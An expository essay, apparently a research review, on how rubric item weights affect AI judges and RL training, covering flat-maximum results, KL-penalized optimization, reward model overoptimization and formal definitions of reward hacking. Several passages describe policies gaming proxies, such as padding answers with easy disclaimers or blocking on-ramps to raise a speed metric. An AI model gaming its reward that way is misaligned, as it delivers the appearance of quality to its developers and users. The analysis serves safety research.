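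| Rubric | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama | PPE, GPT-4o | PPE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 66.9% |
| Items from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 41.5% | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Items from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| Refined items, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% | 71.2% | 68.2% |
| Refined items, model-assigned weights | 72.4% | 63.5% | 72.6% | 69.7% |
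| Refined items, correlation-adjusted weights | 73.3% | 64.8% | 73.7% | 70.9% |

With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, the three weightings differ by at most 3.3 points, while the best set of items, even with equal weights, scores 27 points higher than the worst. Most of that gap came from letting the model see sample answers. Refining the items further added only 3.2 points, about as much as the choice of weights. Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, a separate study of rubric weights, found similarly small gains in ranking.

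On 350 pairs, 3.3 points is a net difference of about twelve pairs. With stopping points of 5, 10, 15 and 20 rejections, the accuracy of equal weights was 68.6%, 67.4%, 70.0% and 66.3%, with no clear pattern, so a few points could be noise. But the weights probably have a small, real effect, because the three weightings come in the same order in all four columns and 2.5 points on PPE is about 255 pairs.

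Some of the gain from unequal weights may have nothing to do with the items' importance. Shen and colleagues count one answer as preferred only if its score is strictly higher. Equal weights on yes-or-no items often produce ties, and unequal weights rarely do. If ties count as errors, almost any unequal weighting has an advantage. Frequent ties scored this way would also explain why generic items could do worse than chance on JudgeBench.

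The weights mattered more when the items were worse. When the researchers drew the sample answers from GPT-4o and a small Llama model, equal weights fell to 54.3% and adjusted weights to 60.3%, a gap of six points. The gap widened to 6.8 points when the process ran until twenty rejections, but adjusted weights stayed at 73.1%, which suggests that the extra items partly repeated what others already measured.

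### Correcting for items that overlap

If three items all reward clear organization in slightly different words, equal weights count organization three times. The correlation adjustment is meant to reduce this. Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the chance that a weighted rubric picks the wrong answer, and the bound shrinks as the following ratio grows:

$$\frac{(w'\mu)^2}{w'\Sigma w}$$

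Here $\mu$ holds one number per item, saying how well its verdicts track the right preference, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the items' errors. The best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but computing $\mu$ requires knowing the right preferences. The researchers instead transform the items into uncorrelated combinations, assume that each combination is equally informative, and weight them equally. In terms of the original items, the weights are

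$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This needs only unlabeled verdicts, from which they estimate $\Sigma$.

For three standardized items, two of which correlate 0.8 while the third is unrelated to both, the formula gives weights of 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The overlapping pair has a combined weight of 1.49, and exact duplicates would have 1.41, so the formula removes only part of the double counting. The adjusted composite correlates 0.99 with the equally weighted one, so the small gains in accuracy are unsurprising. If all the items correlate equally, the formula gives equal weights.

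The adjustment assumes that correlated items repeat each other, whereas the eigenvector rule of Davis-Stober and colleagues treats whatever the cues share as a sign of the outcome. The eigenvector rule gave the largest weight to a cue that correlated .6 with each of five others. For the same six cues, the new formula gives that cue a weight of −0.63 and the others 0.96 each. Shen and colleagues require weights of zero or more, which their formula does not guarantee. Unlabeled verdicts cannot show which assumption is right, since items may correlate either because they repeat each other or because good answers tend to meet many of them.

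### The same rubrics as a training reward

Shen and colleagues also used their rubrics to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 4,000 prompts from real conversations. They used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They then tested the trained models on two benchmarks that come with their own rubrics: BiGGen Bench, which covers general tasks, and the hard portion of HealthBench. Scores are percentages.

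| Training reward | BiGGen, Qwen | BiGGen, Llama | HealthBench-Hard, Qwen | HealthBench-Hard, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.9 | 67.0 | 55.9 | 37.1 |
| Items from the prompt and sample answers | 79.2 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 47.2 |
| Refined items, equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 | 60.1 | 47.6 |
| Refined items, model-assigned weights | 80.6 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 48.5 |
| Refined items, correlation-adjusted weights | 82.8 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 49.3 |

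Better items help much less here than on JudgeBench. Refining the items while keeping equal weights raised the scores by 0.4 to 2.1 points, and the choice of weights then changed the scores by 1.6 to 3.1 points. In every column, the weights made at least as much difference as the refinement. The study reports a single figure for each setting without error bars, so this evidence is only suggestive.

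The policies can also differ more on a single measure than in their overall scores. On HealthBench-Hard, the Qwen policy trained with equal weights scored 54.9 for completeness, below the untrained model's 59.2, while the policy trained with adjusted weights scored 71.7. The two trained policies' overall scores were 1.6 points apart. If repeated runs confirmed this pattern, two weightings could produce policies that behave noticeably differently but score about the same overall.

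The training reward rose by about 150 to 160% for Qwen with adjusted weights and by 10 to 20% under the older rubrics. These figures are not comparable because each reward uses its own list of items, and some lists leave more room to improve than others.

### How much expert weights express

A language model assigned the weights in that study. Weights from human experts might contain more information, and in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much more. They took 60 expert-written rubrics, half for professional tasks from the benchmark GDPval and half for command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. A panel of five personas, such as an emergency medical director or a clinical documentation auditor, then voted on whether each item was essential to its task. GPT-5.5 wrote and played the personas, so their votes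 are a stand-in for expert opinion.

For each rubric, Aich and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the sizes of the items' weights and the number of "essential" votes each item got. In 12 rubrics every item got the same number of votes, so the correlation was undefined. Across the other 48, the correlation averaged 0.195. It was negative in 10 of them, meaning the panel tended to consider the heavier items less essential.

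Weak agreement with five simulated voters does not prove that the experts chose badly, because an item can get only six different vote totals, which pulls the correlation toward zero. Chance may also explain the ten rubrics with negative correlations. The reported statistics imply that the correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.30 across rubrics, and chance alone would produce that much spread in rubrics of a dozen items. With that spread, about 12 of 48 rubrics would have negative correlations even if the true correlation were 0.2 in every rubric.

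On average, 83.5% of the points went to items that most of the panel called essential. The experts put most of the points in roughly the right place, and the disagreement is about how to divide them. The highest score an answer could keep after failing one essential item and meeting all the others averaged 95%.

Putting a rubric's weights in the wrong order may do little harm when ranking finished answers. If eleven items vary equally and each pair correlates at 0.3, a composite with weights running from 11 down to 1 correlates at 0.91 with a composite that reverses those weights. If the items are uncorrelated, the two composites correlate at 0.57. How much the experts' weights matter therefore depends on how strongly the verdicts on the items correlate. In a rubric, those verdicts usually come from one judge.

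### When the judge supplies the correlation

In the Oregon admissions data, a testing company, a college and a published guide to colleges each supplied one of the cues without knowing what the others had recorded, so the correlations between the cues came from the students. A language model that marks twenty items on one answer reads the same text each time. If fluent writing makes it more lenient on every item, which psychologists call a halo effect, the verdicts will correlate even when the underlying qualities do not.

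There is little direct evidence on how strongly AI judges' item verdicts correlate, but a halo effect can produce a flat maximum by itself. Suppose eleven qualities are unrelated, but the judge's general impression accounts for 30% of the variance in each verdict. The verdicts then correlate 0.3 with one another, and the composites from rank weights and equal weights correlate 0.98, compared with 0.88 without the halo.

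The judge's overall impression of an answer shifts all eleven verdicts in the same direction, while the separate qualities partly cancel, so the impression makes up 82% of the variance of the equally weighted total. Two weightings agree because both mostly measure how much the judge liked the answer, so this kind of flatness is not evidence of accuracy. If the impression tracks quality, the rubric works with any weights, but if it tracks length or confidence, changing the weights will not fix the problem.

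The JudgeBench results make it unlikely that halo explains everything. Without a rubric, GPT-4o's overall preference was right 55.6% of the time, and using the refined items with equal weights raised accuracy to 70.0%. If the verdicts only reflected a general impression, rewriting the items should have made little difference. The argument is weaker for the PPE pairs, where the overall preference was already right 67.1% of the time and the refined items with equal weights added about four percentage points.

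A direct test would have a different person mark each item, so that no single impression could affect them all, and then compare the correlations between items with those from one AI judge. If the separate verdicts correlated much less, most of the flatness would come from the judge. The test could use stored answers, without training anything.

### What stored answers cannot show

Training can change the correlations that a researcher measures on stored answers. These correlations could change a lot under Recursive Rubric Decomposition, because it tries to split any item that more than two of the eight sample answers meet, and so favors items that a policy has not yet learned.

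Two scores can correlate highly on stored answers and still create opposite incentives when used as training rewards. In the example with six cues, the adjusted weights were −0.63 for the first cue and 0.96 for the rest, and the adjusted composite correlates 0.99 with the equally weighted one. The two are nearly interchangeable for ranking finished answers. In training, however, the equally weighted composite would reward a policy for meeting the first cue, while the adjusted composite would reward it for failing that cue.

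## What theory predicts when the score is maximized

Whether two rewards with opposite incentives produce different policies depends on what limits the policies' scores. The limit may be a penalty on distance from the starting model, the extra effort some items take, or a maximum answer length. Simple models of these limits have exact solutions, and the flat maximum effect survives in some but not in others.

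### A penalty on distance from the starting model

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to a prompt, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training, then the KL distance is

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence from the starting model is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of the factor by which training multiplied each answer's probability. It is measured in nats and is zero if nothing has changed. Picking the best of $n$ answers also shifts the distribution of answers away from the starting model's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the distance as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats for the best of 16 answers and 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

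Suppose training maximizes the average score minus $\beta D$, so that a smaller $\beta$ means more optimization pressure. As Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) note in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, the best policy is then a reweighted version of the starting model:

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

where $s(y)$ is the score. In the simplest case, the item scores $x$ in the starting model's answers are normally distributed with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The reward is $w'x$ and the true value is $v'x$. Multiplying a normal density by $e^{w'x/\beta}$ moves its mean by $\Sigma w/\beta$ and leaves the covariance matrix as it was. The KL distance is therefore $w'\Sigma w/2\beta^2$, and the average true value rises by $v'\Sigma w/\beta$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

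$$\text{gain in true value}=\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2D}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true value among the starting model's answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two composites in those answers.

Training on the true weights would gain $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$, so training on the wrong weights achieves a share $\rho$ of the gain available at that distance. With four items that correlate 0.5, using equal weights instead of (4, 3, 2, 1) keeps 98% of the gain, and reversing the weights keeps 92%. With correlations of −0.3, equal weights keep only 53%. These shares are the same as on fixed data, and they don't change with the amount of optimization pressure.

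The six-cue example is also harmless here. At half a nat, equal weights raise the first cue by 0.97 standard deviations, and the adjusted weights raise it by 0.92 even though they give it a negative weight. The policy can only change how often it gives answers that the starting model already gives. In those answers the first cue is usually high when the others are, so raising the other five raises the first too.

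The ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ applies to much more than this optimum, but the share $\rho$ is less general. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof of the ceiling for normally distributed true values. For any positive number $t$, an inequality from information theory limits the gain to $D/t+t\sigma^2/2$, and minimizing this over $t$ gives the ceiling. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends a bound of this form to any reward whose extreme values are no more common than a normal distribution's, which includes every bounded reward.

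What replaces it is an identity that Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove for any distribution of scores, assuming only that training reaches the exact optimum:

$$\text{gain in true value}=\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(\text{true value},\ \frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{s/\beta}]}\right)$$

Under light pressure, the exponential is close to a straight line, and the gain depends on the ordinary correlation between score and value. Under heavy pressure, the few highest-scoring answers dominate the covariance. Two weightings can correlate highly across all stored answers and still produce different policies if they give the highest scores to different answers. A developer could use stored answers to estimate the gain for each weighting without any training, but the estimate becomes unreliable once it depends on answers too rare to appear in the sample.

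Actual training may also fall short of the optimum. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments on safety and summarization, picking the best of $n$ answers came close to the theoretical limit, while GRPO and two other training methods gained noticeably less reward for the same KL distance.

### When the true reward rises and then falls

The formula for normal scores predicts that true value keeps rising with $\sqrt{D}$. Gao and colleagues tested how long this holds for reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and then optimized language models against the smaller ones.

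The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With $d=\sqrt{D}$, the following curves fit the large model's score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In these formulas, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, unrelated to the penalty. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to about 6 nats, and the curve then correctly predicted results up to 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the second curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

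Random noise is not enough to explain the fall. If the score is a normally distributed true value plus independent normal noise, the expected true value rises by a fixed fraction of any increase in the score, so it never declines. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors of their reward models must have had some other form. In a later model by Aouad and colleagues, the amount of preference data limits the gain. The gain from $M$ comparisons is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\log M\}}$, so a developer should let the KL distance grow only with the logarithm of the data. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Experts who write a rubric's weights do not fit them to comparisons, so the law gives no direct limit for rubrics.

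Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a more extreme failure. They write the reward as true value plus error and show that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under an exponential distribution, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL distance from the starting model close to zero. Such a policy behaves like the starting model except that it very rarely gives an answer with an enormous error. True value barely improves if it has no heavy tail itself. This result needs no assumption about how error and value are related, but it does need a reward without an upper limit. A rubric score has an upper limit, so this failure cannot occur with one.

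Kwa and colleagues also have a reassuring result for light-tailed error. If the error is independent of true value and true value has no upper limit, true value grows without bound as the penalty shrinks. Their printed proof assumes the limit it is supposed to establish, but the result can be shown directly. The exponential of a sum is a product, so under independence the optimal policy reweights true value exactly as it would if there were no error.

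Wrong weights violate the independence assumption because their error, $(w-v)'x$, is made up of the same items as the true value. Kwa and colleagues show how much this matters with an example in which true value is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for middling answers (those within one unit of average) and is zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but very high scores come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors. The paper gives the average true value of those answers as 0 in the limit. It should be 1, because the score still favors the best of the middling answers, but with either value, more optimization pressure stops helping.

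Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the quantity that the flat maximum effect concerns. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with true reward in the behavior of the starting policy. Their theorem also assumes that the trained policy does nothing the starting policy would never do. With both gains in standard deviations,

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

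The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)-1$ over the trained policy's answers, and it penalizes rare answers much more heavily than KL does. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows true reward and a part uncorrelated with it, then bounds how much the second part can contribute.

For two composites that correlate 0.98 and have normal scores, the guarantee holds only up to a distance of 2.4 nats, about as far as picking the best of 29 answers. True value keeps rising beyond that point in the normal case, although the proof no longer applies. With other distributions, true value can fall. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulations, average speed correlated with short journeys as long as the cars drove as people usually do. A policy trained to maximize average speed had its cars block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving but left other drivers waiting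 indefinitely.

They also trained a language model, with a large reward model again supplying the true reward. The true reward started at 16.4 and fell to 9.2 without a penalty. At the best penalty strengths, it rose from 16.4 to 16.8 with KL and 16.9 with $\chi^2$.

### Items that are met or unmet

Normal distributions describe rubric items poorly, because each verdict is yes or no. Suppose the starting model meets item $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the other items. The reweighted policy then treats each item separately and multiplies the odds of meeting it by $e^{w_i/\beta}$:

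$$\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}=\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\,e^{w_i/\beta}$$

where $q_i$ is the probability after training. If $w_i/\beta=2$, the odds rise 7.4 times. (For a rubric of eleven equally weighted items and a reward between 0 and 1, this corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.045.)

The table shows two items, a common one that half of the starting model's answers meet and a rare one that 1% meet. The first two rows differ only in the weight of the rare item. The last two rows adjust $\beta$ so that each weighting reaches the KL distance that the other reached in the first two rows.

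| Weights (common, rare) | Common item after training | Rare item after training | KL distance in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 88% | 7% | 0.40 |
| 1 and 3, same $\beta$ | 88% | 80% | 3.53 |
| 1 and 1, smaller $\beta$ | 99.7% | 74% | 3.53 |
| 1 and 3, larger $\beta$ | 73% | 16% | 0.40 |

In the starting model's answers, the two composites correlate at 0.94 because the rare item hardly varies. But when the score is maximized, tripling that item's weight raises its frequency from 7% to 80%.

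Most of that jump, however, occurs because a heavier weight makes it worthwhile to move further from the starting model. A policy trained with equal weights reaches 74% when it moves equally far. If the rare item is truly worth three times as much as the common one, equal weights achieve 98% of the possible gain at a distance of 3.53 nats and 84% at 0.40 nats. The weight of a rare item can therefore decide whether the policy learns it at all if the developer fixes $\beta$, but much of the flatness survives if the developer fixes the KL distance instead.

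Assuming independence probably exaggerates the problem a little. If the rare item only ever appears in answers that also meet the common one, equal weights at the original $\beta$ raise it to 12% instead of 7%. GRPO makes the problem worse. If 1% of answers meet an item, a group of sixteen has a 15% chance of including at least one that does, and in groups with none, the item's weight has no effect on the update. A policy may therefore stay far below 80% for a long time, whatever the optimum is.

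### Mistakes among the best answers

Heavy pressure concentrates the policy on high-scoring answers, so scoring mistakes there should do the most harm. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by assuming that the score depends only on true quality and that both are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the starting model's answers. The KL distance from the starting model then depends only on $\beta$, and the average true quality after training is a weighted average in which answers with score $u$ get weight $e^{u/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, where the KL distance is 1.3 nats, the top tenth of the scores gets 63% of the weight.

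Zhang and colleagues compared scores that reverse the order of the best answers with scores that reverse the order of the worst. Errors at the bottom soon stopped mattering, while errors at the top made performance collapse as the KL distance grew. The size of the collapse depends on how many of the top answers are reversed. If the score reverses the best half, true quality under maximum pressure ends at 0.5, where it started. If it reverses only the best tenth, true quality still reaches 0.9.

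The second assumption excludes the kind of error that wrong weights cause. Two answers of equal quality can get different scores if they meet different items, so a rubric score does not depend on quality alone. For normal distributions, the formula still gives 96% of the gain when two composites correlate 0.96 overall, even though they may correlate only 0.73 in the top hundredth. The composites can disagree about the order of the best answers with little loss if all of those answers are much better than the starting model's average.

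Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on weighted rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt, with weights from 1 to 3, then compared pairs of strong answers and revised the rubric to tell them apart. On medical prompts, the policy trained on first drafts beat Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, in 21.7% of comparisons. With rubrics refined on four varied pairs, the win rate was 34.4%, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer training runs, the policies trained on first drafts peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the most refined rubrics did not decline until late in the run.

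The refined rubrics were still not very accurate at ranking strong answers. Refinement on varied pairs raised the share of pairs of strong answers they ranked correctly from 40.3% to 47.9%, counting ties as errors. Refinement on four less varied pairs gave 49.2% but a lower win rate, so accuracy among strong answers does not fully explain the results. The experiment also changed the items and weights together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the weights. Zhang and colleagues used a weighted average for simplicity and do not consider it the best way to combine items.

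### Items that differ in effort

If the item scores are normally distributed, the KL penalty for moving their averages by $m$ is $\tfrac12 m'\Sigma^{-1}m$ nats, so it penalizes changes least when they follow the starting model's correlations. Economists start instead with the effort that each task takes. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed workers who divide their effort among several tasks. In 2002, George Baker used the angle between what a performance measure rewards and what the employer values to describe how badly the measure distorts that effort.

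In a version with quadratic costs, an agent raises the attributes by $x$ at a cost of $\tfrac12 x'Cx$ and earns $w'x$. The agent does best by choosing $x=C^{-1}w$. If the employer scales the reward as well as possible, the value produced minus the cost of effort is the following share of what the true weights $v$ would achieve:

$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{(v'C^{-1}w)^2}{v'C^{-1}v\;\cdot\;w'C^{-1}w}$$

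Suppose one attribute has a cost of 0.1 and a true value of 0.1, and another has a cost of 1 and a true value of 1. Equal weights give an efficiency of $2^2/(1.1\times 11)$, or 0.33, when the score is maximized. In fixed data where the two attributes correlate 0.5, the equally weighted composite correlates 0.90 with true value.

With the true weights, the agent raises both attributes by 1. With equal weights and the same total effort, it raises the easier attribute by 3.2 and the valuable one by 0.3, which yields 57% as much value. The efficiency of 0.33 is the square of 0.57. A policy in the same position would fill its answers with easy disclaimers and neglect the dose calculation.

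Apart from the square, this is the formula for the correlation between two composites, with $C^{-1}$ in place of $\Sigma$. The normal case is an example, because a KL penalty has the cost matrix $C=\Sigma^{-1}$. Whether the flat maximum effect survives therefore depends on how the attributes are linked in production. If working on one makes the other easier, $C^{-1}$ has positive off-diagonal entries and the weights matter less, as they do for positively correlated cues. If the attributes compete for the same effort, those entries are negative and the weights matter more.

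Correlations between cues in stored answers are a good guide to what training will do only if the cues have the same cause. If the policy can add a clear warning without the careful reasoning behind a correct dose, the correlation between clear warnings and correct doses does little to predict the effect of training. In the six-cue example, a policy that could change each cue separately and equally easily would lower the first cue under the adjusted weights and raise it under equal weights.

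This model probably overstates the harm for rubrics because it lets attributes grow without limit. If one sentence satisfies a rubric item, a policy earns those points once, and after that only the other items can raise its score. The danger is greatest early in training, or for items that reward a quantity, such as the number of possible diagnoses an answer lists.

### Limits that force a choice

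An answer with a length limit may not have room for everything that earns points. In the hemophilia case, telling the user to call for help earns 10 points, a specific dose earns 8 and fluid resuscitation earns 7. If there is room for the call and only one of the other two, the best answer includes the dose and scores 18 of 25. A physician could lower the weight on fluids to 1 or raise it to 7.9 without changing the best answer, but at 8.1 the best answer would include fluids instead of the dose.

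Under maximization, changing the weights thus has no effect over long ranges, with sudden jumps between them. A KL penalty smooths the jumps. The two answers score 0.72 and 0.68 under the original weights, so the penalized optimum multiplies the odds of the first over the second by only 1.5 at $\beta=0.1$, but by 55 at $\beta=0.01$.

The loss in true value does not have to be large when the answer jumps. Let $x_v$ be the best answer under the true weights and $x_w$ the best under the weights in use. Since $x_w$ scores at least as high as $x_v$ under $w$,

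$$v'(x_v-x_w)\ \le\ (v-w)'(x_v-x_w)$$

The loss is therefore at most the sum of the weight errors on the items where the two answers differ. If fluids are truly worth 7 and the physician writes 8.1, the policy loses 1 point, within the limit of 1.1. This limit holds for any restriction on the possible answers. Small errors in the weights can completely change what the policy writes, but they can cause only a small loss. The limit does not rule out a large loss when the errors are large.

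Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe similar jumps in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, for environments with a finite number of states and actions. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces and corners. Any reward is a linear function on this solid, so its maximum is at a corner. Training on a proxy moves the policy in the direction of the proxy until it meets a face. The policy then has to follow the face, and if the new direction points away from the true reward, true reward starts to fall. As the proxy gets further from the true reward, the proxy's optimum eventually switches to a different corner.

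True reward fell at some point in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments on small simulated environments. Whether it falls depends on the starting policy, the angle between the two rewards, and the shape of the solid.

Karwowski and colleagues also prove that if the angle between proxy and true reward is at most $\theta$, a step cannot reduce true reward as long as the proxy gain per unit of distance is at least $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. This condition resembles the one Laidlaw and colleagues derived, because if the correlation $r$ is the cosine of an angle, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is its sine. The two results differ mainly in how they measure distance. Stopping when the condition fails prevented every decline in the experiments, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because the rule stops as soon as any possible true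 reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

### How exact the weights must be for complete safety

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when improving a proxy can never reduce true reward. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that weights them equally is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the third room is instead worth 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning the third alone, although the first two are worth only 2.5 together.

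By the same test, equal weights are safe for the three positive items in the hemophilia case, which are worth 10, 8 and 7. They are not safe for four items worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, because the first item is worth more than the last two together. Yet for those four items the composites correlate 0.98 when the items correlate 0.5, so complete safety is a far stricter standard than a high correlation.

The rooms example allows only policies that do the same thing every time. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may act at random, with any probabilities, then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The proof assumes a finite environment and rewards that add up over states and actions. With rooms worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a robot could clean the first two rooms on 60% of days and do nothing on the others. Under equal weights, this policy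 scores 1.2 and always cleaning the third room scores 1, but their true values are 1.5 and 2. But if the set of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

The stricter result applies because a language model is a probability distribution over answers, so essentially any change in a rubric's relative weights makes the rubric hackable. But under this definition of hackability, a tiny reversal counts the same as a disastrous one, whether or not training would ever produce the policies involved. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict.

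### When every item can be met

The robot in that example can clean all three rooms, which is the best outcome under any positive weights. Similarly, if a rubric's items are compatible and fit into one answer, the answer that meets them all is best under every set of positive weights, even if different weights rank the other answers differently. The weights still affect which items the policy learns first, and so which ones it has neglected if training stops early.

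With enough training, the remaining harm can come only from what the rubric leaves out, and no choice of positive weights can fix it. The rubric may leave out a quality such as brevity, or fail to rule out responses that satisfy the judge without doing what an item asks.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the first kind of omission. A person cares about several attributes, and an agent maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of them. True value and the proxy both increase with each attribute they include. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so raising one eventually means lowering another. If the optimization converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value, because any resource used on it could have raised an attribute the proxy includes.

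Their stronger theorem states when this makes the person arbitrarily badly off. The attributes the proxy leaves out must be able to fall far enough, and pushing any attribute to an extreme must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is typically due to diminishing returns, which make a third more of what the proxy already rewards worth less than what the agent takes from the other attributes.

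In one of their examples, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. A balanced system has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement and no attribute can fall below zero, maximizing it gives 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for the other two. The total is 14.1, or 71% of the balanced system's value. A proxy that included all four attributes but weighted them 4, 3, 2 and 1 would keep 91%. Leaving out two attributes therefore loses about three times as much value as including all four with those unequal weights.

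Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy during optimization so that, at each stage, it includes the attributes with the highest ratio of marginal value to marginal cost. They prove that small steps then improve true value if returns diminish smoothly and the agent lowers attributes outside the proxy only to raise those in it. For a rubric, this would mean rewriting the items during training, as the policy learns to satisfy the existing items and its answers get worse in ways they don't cover.

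## People who know how they are scored

Job applicants, teachers and borrowers were responding to scoring rules long before language models were. How they raise their scores largely determines whether the cues stay correlated. The correlations survive when people exaggerate on every line of a questionnaire, but weaken when people have to neglect one thing to improve another.

### Applicants who describe an ideal employee

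Personality questionnaires often score five broad traits, including conscientiousness and emotional stability, and applicants can usually tell which answers an employer would prefer. Schmit and Ryan (1993), in *The Big-5 in Personnel-Selection*, found that the standard five-factor model fit students' answers but not those of job applicants, which also contained an "ideal employee" factor that mixed items from several scales. However, Smith, Hanges and Dickson (2001), in *Personnel selection and the five-factor model*, found that the same five factors described applicants about as well as other people, and neither study found that the scales became more distinct among applicants.

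Correlations between scales rise when some applicants exaggerate more than others and do so on every scale. If all applicants exaggerated by the same amount, the correlations would not change, because this would only add a constant to everyone's score. Suppose four traits are unrelated, and exaggeration adds half as much variance to each scale as the trait itself does. The scales then correlate 0.33 with one another. Composites with weights of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 3, 2, 1) correlate 0.97, up from 0.91 without exaggeration, but the equally weighted total now correlates only 0.58 with the total of the honest answers. Applicants' exaggeration thus produces the same false flatness as a judge's halo effect.

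The damage in practice may be small. Research on the ideal-employee factor has generally found that it does not make personality scales worse at predicting job performance, perhaps because applicants who can tell what an employer wants also tend to do well at work. Comparing applicants with students cannot settle the matter, because the two groups differ in more than their motives and the structure of their answers does not show who will be good at the job. Testing that requires a separate measure of performance, such as later ratings by supervisors.

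### Questionnaires that are hard to guess

Some employers ask about an applicant's past instead, for example how many jobs they have held or how many clubs they joined at school. There are two common ways to score such a form. With item keying, the answers to a question form a scale on which more is always better (or always worse). With option keying, each answer gets points according to how well earlier employees who chose it did in the job, so two clubs may get more points than none or five.

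Kluger, Reilly and Russell (1991), in *Faking Biodata Tests*, had people answer as though they were applying for a job. Their answers became more socially desirable, which inflated the item-keyed scores but not the option-keyed ones. Knowing the specific job title also inflated only the item-keyed scores. Someone who always picks the most impressive answer gains little if a different answer earns the most points.

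The experiment compared option keys with item keys, and both can take their weights from outcome data, so it did not test fitted scoring against expert-written scoring. The option-keyed scores probably held up because people could not guess which answers earned points. An expert can write a rule that is also hard to guess, such as "lists two to four possible diagnoses" instead of "lists possible diagnoses". Option keying would not protect against someone who had seen the key, and a policy in training can learn the key by trial. The participants were only pretending to apply, so the experiment measured how far scores rose, not whether either key would still pick out good workers among real applicants.

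In *Beyond the Mean Bias*, Kluger and Colella (1993) randomly selected 214 of 429 applicants for nurse's assistant jobs and warned them not to fake. On questions where the good answer was obvious, warned applicants gave less extreme answers on average, and their answers varied more. On the other questions, the warning did not change the average but reduced the variation. Faking therefore seems to make answers more alike on obvious questions and more varied on obscure ones, perhaps because applicants guess differently about the obscure ones. Since a cue's influence depends on its spread as well as its weight, faking shifts influence from the obvious questions to the obscure ones even if nobody changes the weights. The random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison with students. Some warned applicants presumably still faked, so the experiment may understate the effect.

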